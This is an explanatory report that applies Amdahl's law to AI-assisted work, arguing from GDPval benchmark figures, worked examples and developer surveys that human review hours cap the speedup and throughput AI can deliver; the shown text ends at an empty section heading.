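# Human review hours as a limit on how much work AI can deliver

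## The argument that review time limits what AI can deliver

AI systems can now write reports and computer code much faster than people can, but in many workplaces a qualified person still has to check each piece before anyone relies on it. The time spent checking limits how much faster the whole job can go. This is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for calculating how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up.

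Suppose a market report takes 40 hours of skilled work, with 30 spent collecting figures and writing, and 10 spent checking that the figures match their sources and that the conclusions follow. An AI system takes over the collecting and writing, and a person still spends 10 hours checking. If the AI works ten times as fast as the person did, its part takes 3 hours and the whole report takes 13, a speedup of 3.1 times. If it works a hundred times as fast, its part takes 18 minutes and the report takes 10.3 hours, a speedup of 3.9 times. Even if the AI finished instantly, the 10 hours of checking would remain, so the speedup could not exceed 4 times.

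To get the general rule, let p stand for the share of the original hours that the AI takes over and s for how many times faster it does them. Count the original job as one unit of time. The part that the AI leaves alone still takes 1 − p, and the part it takes over now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speedup, S:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the market report p is 0.75. As s grows, p/s shrinks toward zero and S climbs toward 1/(1 − p), which here is 4. The same formula gives very different results when checking takes up more or less of the original job:

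| Checking as a share of the original hours | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Instant AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The AI's speed matters a great deal when checking is one percent of the job, but when checking is half the job, making the AI more than ten times as fast adds almost nothing to the overall speedup. For the market report, cutting checking from 10 hours to 5 with an AI that is only ten times as fast brings the total to 8 hours, a speedup of 5. An instant AI with 10 hours of checking achieves a smaller speedup.

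### From processors to reviewers

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) defended the single-processor computer against engineers who hoped to reach high speeds by linking many processors. He observed that "data management housekeeping" accounted for 40 percent of the instructions executed in production runs, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. These instructions seemed to have to run one after another, so extra processors would not speed them up. He thought a machine dedicated to a single purpose might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. He put the upper limit at five to seven times the speed of a sequential machine. His paper contains no equations, but the arithmetic can be reconstructed. Half of 40 percent is 20 percent, and one divided by 0.20 is five. A limit of seven requires a share of about 14 percent,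 close to the one-third cut he considered very unlikely. He concluded that effort on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

Two decades later Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote the formula out in order to attack it. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had run three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of each program had to run in sequence, which limits the speedup to roughly 110 to 200 under the formula. The group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 because it let the problem grow with the machine. People who get a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem on it, with a finer grid or more time steps, and the sequential part of the program barely grows. Gustafson therefore measured speedup against the time that one processor would have needed for the bigger problem. Both calculations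 are correct, but Amdahl's assumes a fixed amount of work, while Gustafson's assumes a fixed amount of time.

Amdahl's argument can be applied to AI by replacing sequential instructions with hours of human checking. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this without mentioning Amdahl. It presents an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI deliverables with those of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The paper estimates how long a task takes with AI by adding the AI's running time, the time an expert takes to review the result, and, when the result falls short, the time the expert takes to do the task by hand. If the AI never fails and runs instantly, only the review time remains. Over 220 tasks, an unaided expert took 404 minutes on average and review took 109, so even a perfect AI would make this workflow only about 3.7 times as fast.

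In 2026, software developers who were running several AI agents at a time (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) began applying Amdahl's law to the problem. Mathews (2026), in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, put the maximum speedup at one divided by the share of a workflow that needs human judgment, so a share of 40 percent allows a speedup of 2.5 times and a share of 20 percent allows 5 times. Besides checking the agent's work, this share includes answering its questions, approving its actions and deciding matters of taste. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, compared the developer to a lock in the Python programming language that lets only one thread run at a time, and reasoned that the whole system can deliver work no faster than its review step. He thought most developers could properly review the work of only a low single-digit number of agents. Both writers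 argue from their own experience of running agents, and neither measured the human share.

A small team of OpenAI engineers ran into the same constraint while building a software product entirely from agent-written code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that as the agents sped up, "our bottleneck became human QA capacity" (QA is quality assurance). The team responded by making human review optional and handing most of it to other agents. The account supports the claim that review becomes the bottleneck, but it also gives a reason to doubt that it has to remain one.

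Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes production cheap, growth across the whole economy comes to depend on "human verification bandwidth", the capacity of people to validate what machines have done. Their model is theoretical and assumes that the cost of automating work keeps falling while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, explicitly draws the parallel with Amdahl's law, though the sequential part in his model is the share of decisions that an AI cannot predict from what it already knows.

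*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the tidiest statement of the argument so far, in a proposition called "Ceiling". Suppose a task takes H minutes unaided, and that with AI a worker spends P minutes specifying it, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking the draft. Then the speedup is at most H/(P + L + V), because the denominator leaves out only the time spent on repairs, which can only reduce the speedup. The bound doesn't depend on how often the AI errs or how good the worker is at spotting errors. Lijo compares the result to Amdahl's law.

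He applied it to GDPval's figures for GPT-5, a 2025 model that took about 4.5 minutes per draft, and got a ceiling of 3.56 times an expert's unaided speed. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark had described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that comparison counts only the time the model runs. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that, with review and redoing included, GPT-5 made experts between 1.12 and 1.39 times as fast. Newer models fail less often, which moves the actual speedup toward the ceiling, but it cannot exceed 3.7 while an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft.

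### The quantities in the calculation

The calculation for a real workflow starts with two measurements. *Unaided hours*, H, are the human hours it takes to produce one finished item without AI. *Review hours*, R, are the human hours spent checking one AI output before accepting or rejecting it. The *review ratio*, r, is R divided by H. The *review ceiling*, 1/r, is the largest possible speedup when a person reviews every output and the AI's own work takes no human time. For the market report, H is 40 and R is 10, so r is 0.25 and the ceiling is 4. For GDPval, r is 0.27.

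H is easy to get wrong because a fair comparison counts every human hour spent on an item before somebody uses it, both with AI and without it. The 40 hours for the market report include the checking the firm did before it had AI. GDPval's 404 minutes do not include a second person's review of the expert's work, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge would be common. If a supervisor would have spent the same 109 minutes reviewing the expert's own version, H rises to 513 minutes and the ceiling rises from 3.7 to 4.7.

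The *acceptance rate*, w, is the share of AI outputs that pass review and go into use. Rejected outputs use up review hours too. If the firm has the AI try again after each rejection, and each attempt has the same chance of passing, each accepted item takes R/w review hours on average and the best possible speedup falls to w/r. A firm that rejects half its AI-written market reports spends an average of 20 review hours on each one it keeps, and can work at most twice as fast as before, instead of four times as fast.

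GDPval also uses the letter w, but for a win rate, which is how often expert graders rated the AI's deliverable better than the professional's. Winning is a stricter test than acceptance. When other experts re-examined GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", so a firm might well have used many of them. Lijo writes V for checking time and reserves R for repairs, while Mathews uses H for the human share of the work and Liang uses it for human effort.

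*Throughput* is the number of finished, accepted items per week from a given group of people. It can reach the ceiling before the speed of any single item does. A reviewer with a 40-hour week can check one market report while the AI writes the next, so the reviewer gets through four reports a week whether the AI takes three hours or three minutes to write each one. Keeping a reviewer that busy makes drafts wait longer. According to Mathews, who draws on Donald Reinertsen's work on queues in product development, the queue for a reviewer who is busy 80 percent of the time is four times as long as at 50 percent, and at 95 percent it is nineteen times as long. Finished drafts can therefore wait for days even though the reviewer is working at full capacity.

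Forecasts of AI progress rely on two other measures, and neither includes review hours. The *50 percent time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, publishes the standard estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, based on over a hundred software tasks. A horizon of 40 hours means that the system should succeed at about half of the tasks that would take an expert 40 hours. People often misread it as the length of time an AI can work independently, which METR (2026) explicitly rejects. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's capability update from November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that progress on this measure is also getting harder to track.

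*AI research acceleration* is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to estimate it from inside one of the leading AI companies. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main result is that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably accounts for most of the gain. Researchers already had some AI help in the earlier period, so the figure is only an approximate guide to how fast the work would go without AI.

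### The premises

The algebra is not in dispute, but whether review time limits a particular kind of work depends on four premises, any of which could be false.

1. A human checks every output. If people let some outputs through unread, the average review time per item falls and the ceiling rises, at the risk that errors a reviewer would have caught reach the user.
2. Review hours per output do not fall. If R drops from 10 hours to 5, the ceiling for the market report doubles to 8.
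3. Qualified reviewers are scarce. If a firm can hire or train as many as it likes, total output grows with the number of reviewers even though each item still costs the same human hours.
4. The work asked for stays the same. If people use AI to take on larger items, and checking does not grow in step, H rises while R stays put and the speedup can go well past the original ceiling, as it did for Gustafson's physics programs.

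The ceiling on speedup per item follows from review hours and unaided hours alone, but it limits how much a company or a research field can produce only if there is a shortage of reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the short-run case for such a shortage, which is that running more agents produces more code to review without adding any capacity to review it. Catalini and colleagues add a reason to expect the shortage to last. People learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts of it, so if AI does those parts, fewer juniors become reviewers.

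A shortage of reviewers also makes it harder to maintain the argument's assumption that a human checks everything. When drafts arrive faster than reviewers can read them, either the drafts wait or some go out unread. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an illustration in which machines can do a fifth of the checking and the available people can cover half of the rest, so only 60 percent of outputs get checked. A firm in that position can appear to exceed the limit set by review time just by reviewing less, and its throughput figures will look the same as those of a firm that has found a faster way to check.

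## Counting the human hours that remain and who can supply them

The review ceiling counts only one kind of human time. A person also has to tell the AI system what to make, sometimes sits waiting for it, and repairs drafts that fail the check. Anyone estimating the limit for a real team should start by writing down all four. Lijo adds them up in his model of AI-assisted work, and in words his sum is:

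human hours per item = specifying + blocked waiting + review + (share of drafts repaired × hours per repair)

Suppose that briefing the AI on the market report takes an hour, nobody spends time waiting, review takes 10 hours, and half the drafts need 4 hours of repair. The report then takes 13 human hours on average, compared with 40 hours unaided. That is a speedup of 3.1, below the ceiling of 4.

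The time spent specifying work is easy to undercount because much of it comes before any particular item exists. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI made slow progress at first because its agents lacked tools and written rules, and supplying them became the engineers' main job. A team should spread these set-up hours over all the items that benefit. Forty hours of set-up add less than two minutes to each of 1,500 code changes, roughly the number that team merged in five months, but 13 hours to each of three market reports.

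Time spent waiting for an AI counts as human hours only when it keeps someone from doing other work. In an experiment with coding agents, METR (2026) found that some developers worked on an unrelated task while the agent ran, and then had trouble reporting how long the first task had taken. A separate exploratory study by METR (2026), covering 5,305 agent sessions by seven of its own staff, divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted a window once if the person typed at least one message in it, however many agents were running. This method will miss a good deal of review, since a person can read a draft for half an hour without typing anything.

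A count of review hours has to include the time of everyone who reads the item. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those who compared their work with the time before AI, 49 percent said they now more often encountered authors who could not explain their own code changes, and 26 percent said less often. When an author has not read the code, that reading is left to the reviewer, so a team that times only the author will record a time saving without counting the reviewer's extra work.

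Repair often happens long after an item is supposed to be finished. Lopopolo's engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code that the agents had left behind. At the team's average of 3.5 merged changes per engineer per day, that comes to about 27 minutes of repair per change, and timing each change individually would have missed all of it. An *escaped defect*, an error that review misses and that reaches the user, also takes up hours, usually somebody else's. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other thinks it looks fine and finishes in six. The second analyst appears far more productive, but the wrong figures are still in the brief, and whoever relies on it will have to deal with them.

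### Choosing the baseline

The unaided hours, H, include any review the organization already gave to human work. If an item takes M hours to make by hand and R₀ hours to review, then H is M + R₀, and the review ceiling is (M + R₀)/R. For the market report, counting only the 30 hours of making gives a ceiling of 3 instead of 4, which understates what AI can do. A firm that never used to check its reports is right to use 30, because the 10 hours of review are new work for that firm.

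Code review belongs in the baseline because software teams reviewed code long before AI wrote any of it. R can still differ from R₀. If AI drafts take 15 hours to check because the reviewer has to work out the reasons for the AI's choices, the ceiling for the market report falls to 2.7.

Another mistake is to use review's share of the time after the team has adopted AI in Amdahl's formula. Suppose an AI works ten times as fast as a person, and review takes up 60 percent of the time now needed to finish an item. Dividing 1 by 0.6 gives a limit of 1.7. But the other 40 percent is the AI's running time, and a person would have needed ten times as long for that work. Without AI the item would have taken 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 units of time, so the team is already 4.6 times as fast as before. Review made up 13 percent of the original job, so the ceiling is 7.7 times the original speed. The 1.7 is how much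 faster the team can still get. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* uses the same numbers for a machine with ten processors, and attributes the apparent conflict between the two laws to this confusion over which total the share refers to.

### Time per item, hours per item and throughput

Suppose a team of ten people works 40 hours a week, and each item takes 30 hours to make and 10 hours to review. The team has 400 hours and finishes 10 items a week. Then an AI takes over the making and does it instantly. If all ten people can review, their 400 hours cover 40 items a week. If only three are qualified, they have 120 hours and the team finishes 12 items.

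| | Without AI | Instant AI, all ten review | Instant AI, three review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time to finish one item | 40 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Human hours spent on one item | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Items finished per week | 10 | 40 | 12 |
| Paid hours per finished item | 40 | 10 | 33 |

With three reviewers, each item still takes a quarter of the time it used to, so a study that timed single items would report a speedup of 4. Throughput rises only by a factor of 1.2 because review already took up most of the reviewers' time before the AI arrived. Reviewing ten items a week took 100 of their 120 hours, and they spent the other 20 helping to make the items. As long as review hours per item stay the same, throughput cannot grow by more than the ratio of available reviewer hours to hours already spent on review.

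The first two rows of the table match only because one person at a time works on each item without a break. Two reviewers who each check half of a report can return it in 5 hours, but the review still takes 10 human hours. A draft that waits three days for a reviewer takes longer to finish but uses no more human time.

Throughput also depends on what the team counts as an item. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, warns that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. He infers from the figure that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

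### Whether there are enough reviewers

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on a group of reviewers as an inequality:

outputs per week × review hours per output ≤ reviewer hours per week

He writes the condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs (Lijo uses V for checking time), L is the review time each output needs at the depth the institution requires, and C is the review time available. A team cannot meet the condition by skimming, because L is based on the required depth. If the condition fails, C divided by V × L gives the share of the necessary review that the team can do. For example, three reviewers with a total of 120 hours a week who receive 40 AI drafts needing 10 hours each can do 30 percent of the necessary review. They can check 12 drafts properly and leave 28 unchecked, or spend three hours on each draft.

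The firm may not notice that more errors are getting through, because it sees only the ones its reviewers catch. Suppose one draft in five has an error and a full review always finds it. Before AI, the reviewers caught two errors a week and missed none. If they now check 12 drafts a week and the firm releases all 40, they catch 2.4 errors on average and miss 5.6.

If half the AI drafts fail review, the three reviewers check 12 a week and accept six, fewer than the ten the team finished without AI. The team would deliver more if the other seven people went back to making items by hand. In 280 hours they can make 9.3 items, which need 93 hours of review, assuming handmade items always pass. The remaining 27 reviewer hours cover 2.7 AI drafts, of which 1.3 pass, for a total of 10.7. When review time is the limit, a draft that is more likely to pass is worth more to the team, even if it took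 30 hours to make.

The seven could also prepare AI drafts for the reviewers. Developers in the Newman survey rated similar arrangements, where authors and tools do more of the checking before review, among the most helpful. Suppose the seven spend 14 hours on each draft, and this cuts the expert review from 10 hours to 6 and lets every draft pass. The team then finishes 20 items a week instead of 12. Each item takes 20 human hours instead of 10, so the speedup per item looks worse even though throughput rises.

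Naito studies institutions that cannot choose how many submissions they receive, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If review work grows by a fixed percentage each year while the staff grows by a fixed number of people, the work eventually exceeds the staff's hours, whatever the starting point. At 30 percent growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only 2.6 years. Naito has not fitted the model to data. A firm is in a better position than a patent office because it decides how many drafts to ask for, but it gives up that advantage if it lets its agents produce as much as they can.

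### Where more reviewer hours come from

The quickest source of more review hours is people who already know how to review but spend most of their week on other work. The median developer in the Newman survey reviewed for 6 to 10 hours a week. Someone who reviewed for 40 hours would supply at most four to nearly seven times as much. Few people could keep that up, since 56 percent of respondents said review now left them more mentally drained than before AI, while 24 percent disagreed.

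Some of this shift happened with much weaker tools. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that after the first preview of GitHub's Copilot coding assistant, core contributors to open-source projects reviewed about 6 percent more code changes, relative to other contributors, and committed less code of their own. The paper reports a 42.9 percent fall in commits, but its coefficient, −0.357 on a log scale, works out to 30 percent. The experts gave up some of their own coding to review. An instant AI that wrote the code would remove that loss, but in these projects the experts' own code was still worth having.

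Policy partly determines who counts as qualified to review work. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cited a Financial Times report that Amazon, after a series of outages, had begun to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon denied to Fortune (2026) that it had such a requirement. In the ten-person team, a rule that took away seven members' right to approve work would cut throughput from 40 items a week to 12, with the same AI and staff.

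Many software teams say they are already short of reviewers. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. In Newman and colleagues' sample, which comes from one company, 56 percent of the developers who could compare said keeping up with review had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted took part. This study has a commercial tie too, since Newman did the work as an intern at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and the other three researchers work there.

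Training makers to review takes longer and at first reduces the review hours available. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes managers who deliberately give reviews to less experienced people to build their skills, though this conflicts with the immediate need for an expert to find the defects. If the training works, it still adds more review hours than it uses. Suppose one of the seven makers needs a year of practice with four hours a week of a reviewer's time. That uses about 200 reviewer hours, enough to review 20 items. Once qualified, the new reviewer adds four items a week and makes up the loss in five weeks.

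People may no longer learn to review this way. In the Newman survey, 62 percent said their exchanges with authors during review felt less like mentoring than before AI, and 19 percent disagreed. One interviewee described himself as a go-between who passes comments back to a language model. A team like this may produce fewer good reviewers even if more of its members review.

Hiring avoids the delay if qualified people are looking for work. With each new reviewer, the example team can review four more items a week. But when one firm hires a reviewer from another, the total supply in the profession stays the same. That supply grows only through training.

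### Taking on larger work

Gustafson answered Amdahl that people use a more powerful machine to run bigger jobs, and he wrote the speedup on those jobs as

scaled speedup = s′ + p′ × N

where N is the number of processors, and s′ and p′ are the shares of the running time on the parallel machine that go to sequential and parallel work. The speedup rises in a straight line with N and has no ceiling.

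For a team with AI, the equivalent is to ask for a larger item and spend the same time checking it. Take a market report that covers ten countries instead of one, which would need 300 hours of making by hand. The ceiling depends on how much longer the larger report takes to check:

| Review of a report ten times as large | Review hours | Unaided hours | Review ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no longer | 10 | 310 | 31 |
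| Takes twice as long | 20 | 320 | 16 |
| Takes ten times as long | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| Takes a hundred times as long | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1.3 |

Gustafson's programs were in the first row because loading a program and its data took about as long for a big simulation as for a small one. Review comes close to this when the checker can test the result without checking each part, for example by comparing the sum of ten country figures with a regional total from an independent source. A team that reads every line is in the third row. The fourth row applies when the parts have to fit together. As Naito observes, a patent examiner compares each claim with each cited reference, so ten times as many of both means a hundred times as many comparisons.

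Software teams seem to have moved toward larger code changes without finding faster ways to check them. In the Newman survey, 60 percent of those who could compare said they now more often received code changes that were too large, while 13 percent said less often. Similarly, 47 percent said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19 percent said this happened less often. These are developers' own impressions, but they are consistent with teams checking each part of a larger change less thoroughly.

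Even when review takes no longer, a ceiling of 31 exaggerates the benefit, because it compares the AI-assisted report with a ten-country report made by hand, which few clients would have paid for at 310 hours. A METR (2026) note on measuring productivity illustrates the size of the problem with an engineer who works an eight-hour day. Writing a document takes an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer wants a balance of the two, so the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes. The best day is four documents and 0.8 of a code change without AI, and four of each with it. With AI, the old day's work would go 1.67 times as fast. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, which gives a speedup of 3. This is Gustafson's comparison, which starts from the larger job. The value of the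 day's work is 2.24 times as high with AI. METR shows that the gain in value generally falls between the two speedups, provided that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value.

The same gap appears in what people report. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year. The median respondent said AI made their tasks 3 times as fast but increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Both estimates may be too high, since developers in METR's early-2025 experiment overestimated their own time savings by about 40 percentage points.

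Part of the difference is work that people do only because AI has made it easy, which METR calls a "Cadillac task". METR's study of agent sessions cites an Anthropic survey in which staff said they would not otherwise have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work. METR also examined eight code changes by one of its own staff. The person would not have done three and a half of them without AI, and those made up about 47 percent of the estimated unaided hours. Epoch AI estimated unaided hours for contributions to OpenAI's Codex code and treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved for the same reason.

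Such work still needs checking, and it draws on the same scarce review hours as work that matters more. A team short of reviewers should therefore compare items by the value they yield per review hour. If clients value the ten-country report as much as five single-country ones and it takes 20 hours to check, each review hour yields 2.5 times as much value as it would on single-country reports. If it takes 100 hours, each review hour yields only half as much, and the team would do better to stay with single-country reports. If the report needs 100 hours but the reviewers stop after 20, the team will record the 2.5-fold gain even though four fifths of the checking has not been done.

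## Measuring review time and acceptance rates on real tasks

The calculation for a real workflow requires three measurements: how long the work takes by hand, how long a draft takes to check, and how often a draft passes. GDPval, the OpenAI benchmark behind the 404 and 109 minutes quoted earlier, provides all three for a wide range of office work. The original study tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models perform far better, but the same formulas work with their acceptance rates.

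### How GDPval timed the experts and graded the drafts

Patwardhan and colleagues started from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5 percent of US GDP. In each sector they chose up to five occupations with the largest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, mechanical engineers, concierges and film editors. They recruited professionals with at least four years in the occupation, and 14 on average, to write tasks from their own jobs. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced in response. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated procedure for handling reservations. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation, and the speed figures come from those 220.

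Graders from the same occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so each model's win rate is based on nine comparisons per task. Removing the labels did not fully hide the source, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two human graders agreed 71 percent of the time, so some wins and losses reflect the grader's taste.

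For the unaided hours, the professionals estimated how long each task takes in real life, and other members of the occupation checked and corrected the estimates. For the review hours, software recorded how long each grader took the first time they saw a task. Dividing the average review time by the average unaided time gives the review ratio of 0.27. The win rate is used in place of the acceptance rate, though it is a stricter test.

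### From win rates to speedups

In the simplest case, which Patwardhan and colleagues call "try 1 time, then fix it", the expert gives the AI one chance. If M is the AI's running time and a draft falls short with probability 1 − w, the average time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 won 39 percent of its comparisons, so the expert redoes the other 61 percent of tasks. On average, the expert spends 4.5 minutes waiting for the draft, 109 minutes reviewing it and 246 minutes redoing failed tasks (61 percent of the 404 minutes a task takes without AI). The total is 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12 over 404.

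An expert could also reject the draft and ask for another, up to n times, before falling back on doing the task by hand. Every attempt costs M + R, but the second happens only if the first fails, the third only if the first two fail, and so on. Adding these up gives the study's formula for "try n times, then fix it":

(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

As n grows, (1 − w)ⁿ shrinks toward zero. The work by hand drops out, and the expert needs 1/w attempts on average, so the time becomes (M + R)/w. For GPT-5 that is 113.5 divided by 0.39, or 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39. If the model's own time is small enough to ignore, the speedup simplifies to

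H / (R / w) = w / r

This is the rule from the start of the report. The speedup is above 1 only if w is larger than r, so on GDPval's figures an AI has to succeed more than 27 percent of the time to save the expert any time. Counting GPT-5's 4.5 minutes raises the threshold to 28 percent.

The number of tries does not affect the break-even point. Subtracting H from the formula for n tries and collecting terms leaves

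(1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) × ((M + R)/w − H)

The first factor is always positive, so the AI saves time exactly when (M + R)/w is less than H, whatever n is. Extra tries increase the gain or the loss. A review takes R minutes and has a chance w of saving H minutes, so it is worth doing when w × H exceeds R.

The published results for four OpenAI models follow the rule closely. The first three speedup columns come from the study, and the last is w divided by r.

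| Model | Win rate | Model time alone | One try | Repeated tries | w/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.45 |

The last column is slightly high because it leaves out the time the model takes. An expert who kept asking GPT-4o, the fastest of the four models, for new drafts would go through eight per accepted deliverable and spend 872 minutes reviewing them, more than double the 404 minutes the task takes by hand. o4-mini is just above the threshold and roughly breaks even. Models lower in the table are slower, but experts using them finish sooner, because the model's few minutes matter much less than how often the expert has to ask for another draft.

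The break-even point is a little lower when measured in money. The average task cost $361 of an expert's time and the average review cost $86, or 24 percent as much, so even a perfect AI could make the work at most 4.2 times cheaper. GPT-5 made it 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated tries.

Each percentage point of acceptance adds about 0.04 to the speedup with repeated tries, so small improvements in the drafts help. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its own files for errors and bad formatting, its win rate rose by 5 points. That would raise the speedup from 1.39 to about 1.57, and the only extra human time would be writing the prompt once.

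A team can apply the same rule to its own work, but it needs a fair number of drafts to get a usable answer. If its reviewers accept 20 of 50 drafts, the acceptance rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of almost 14 points either way. At GDPval's review ratio, the speedup could then be anything from just under 1 to 2, so the team cannot be confident that the AI saves time. With 200 drafts and the same acceptance rate, the range narrows to between 1.2 and 1.7.

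### What a losing draft is worth

Both formulas assume that an expert who rejects a draft does the whole task from scratch. Lijo drops that assumption and calculates how much the speedup could change. If every rejected draft needs a full redo, one try with GPT-5 gives a speedup of 1.12. If the expert can fix any draft instantly, the speedup reaches GPT-5's ceiling of 3.56. The speedup is 1.7 if repairing a rejected draft takes half as long as doing the task by hand, and 2.3 if it takes a quarter as long.

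The experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables provide some evidence on where in that range it belonged. They judged about 29 percent of these bad or catastrophic, 23 percent better than the professional's version, and the rest acceptable but subpar. The 23 percent again shows how much graders disagree. A firm willing to use anything that was not bad or catastrophic would therefore have accepted up to 82 percent of GPT-5's drafts instead of 39 percent. With the same drafts, its speedup would have been about 2.2 with one try and 2.9 with repeated tries.

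If that firm lowers its standard for the AI's drafts, H should fall too, because a professional who is allowed to hand in subpar work can probably finish in less than 404 minutes. The rating also includes catastrophic drafts that no firm can let through, such as those with a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. These made up about 3 percent of the losing deliverables, or nearly 2 percent of all deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their speed estimates do not account for the consequences of such mistakes. They also assume that the expert's review is perfect, so none of these figures include the harm from defects the expert misses.

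### How far to trust 109 minutes

The review time determines the ceiling, but it is the weakest number in the calculation. The software timed grading, which required studying an unfamiliar request and its reference files, reading at least two deliverables, and justifying a ranking in writing. A manager who set the task already knows the background and has only one draft to read, so might finish sooner. But a grader can decide which of two budgets is better without confirming every figure in either, and isn't responsible if the winner turns out to be wrong. Someone about to send the budget to a client might take much longer. If a proper check takes an hour, the ceiling rises from 3.7 to 6.7, and if it takes three hours, the ceiling falls to 2.2.

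The unaided time is uncertain too. In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues explain that the expert who wrote each task estimated its completion time, and they acknowledge that these estimates may be too high or too low. Their summary statistics for the same 220 tasks also give an average completion time of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) instead of 404 minutes. With 569 minutes, the review ratio is 0.19, the ceiling is 5.2 and an AI breaks even at an acceptance rate of 19 percent. Including a review of the professional's own work in the baseline would raise the ceiling further.

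Averages can mislead about a particular task. Half of the 220 tasks take five hours or less, a quarter take under 2.4 hours, and the longest takes 100 hours. The reviewer of a short task still has to understand the request and files, so review may take up a larger share of the task's time. If checking a 2.4-hour task takes one hour, the AI has to succeed 42 percent of the time to be worth using. The models won most often on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Review may therefore leave the least time to save on the tasks AI does best.

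The figure for repeated tries also depends on the assumption that a second attempt at a task is as likely to succeed as the first. The study's formula allows a different win rate for each task, but the published speedups use the average rate for all of them. Suppose GPT-5 passes 60 percent of the time on half the tasks and 18 percent of the time on the other half, which still averages 39 percent. An expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one passes would need 189 minutes for each easier task and 631 for each harder one. The average would be 410 minutes, which eliminates the speedup. An expert who can tell the two kinds of task apart could use the AI for the easier half and do the rest by hand, for a speedup of 1.36. Most of the gain from trying again therefore depends on recognizing early which tasks the model is likely to fail.

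Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula underestimates the models, for two reasons. An expert who has seen a draft fail can adjust the request, which should make the next attempt more likely to succeed. The second review should also go faster than the first because the expert already knows the material. The published figures don't show whether these effects outweigh the differences between tasks, which work in the opposite direction.

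GDPval also gives the model a complete brief and doesn't count the time an expert would need to write it. When the researchers cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure or how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse. An expert who saves time by writing a shorter brief can therefore lose it again in rejected drafts. But if a full brief takes half an hour to write, the ceiling drops from 3.7 to 2.9 even if no draft fails.

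### Newer acceptance rates

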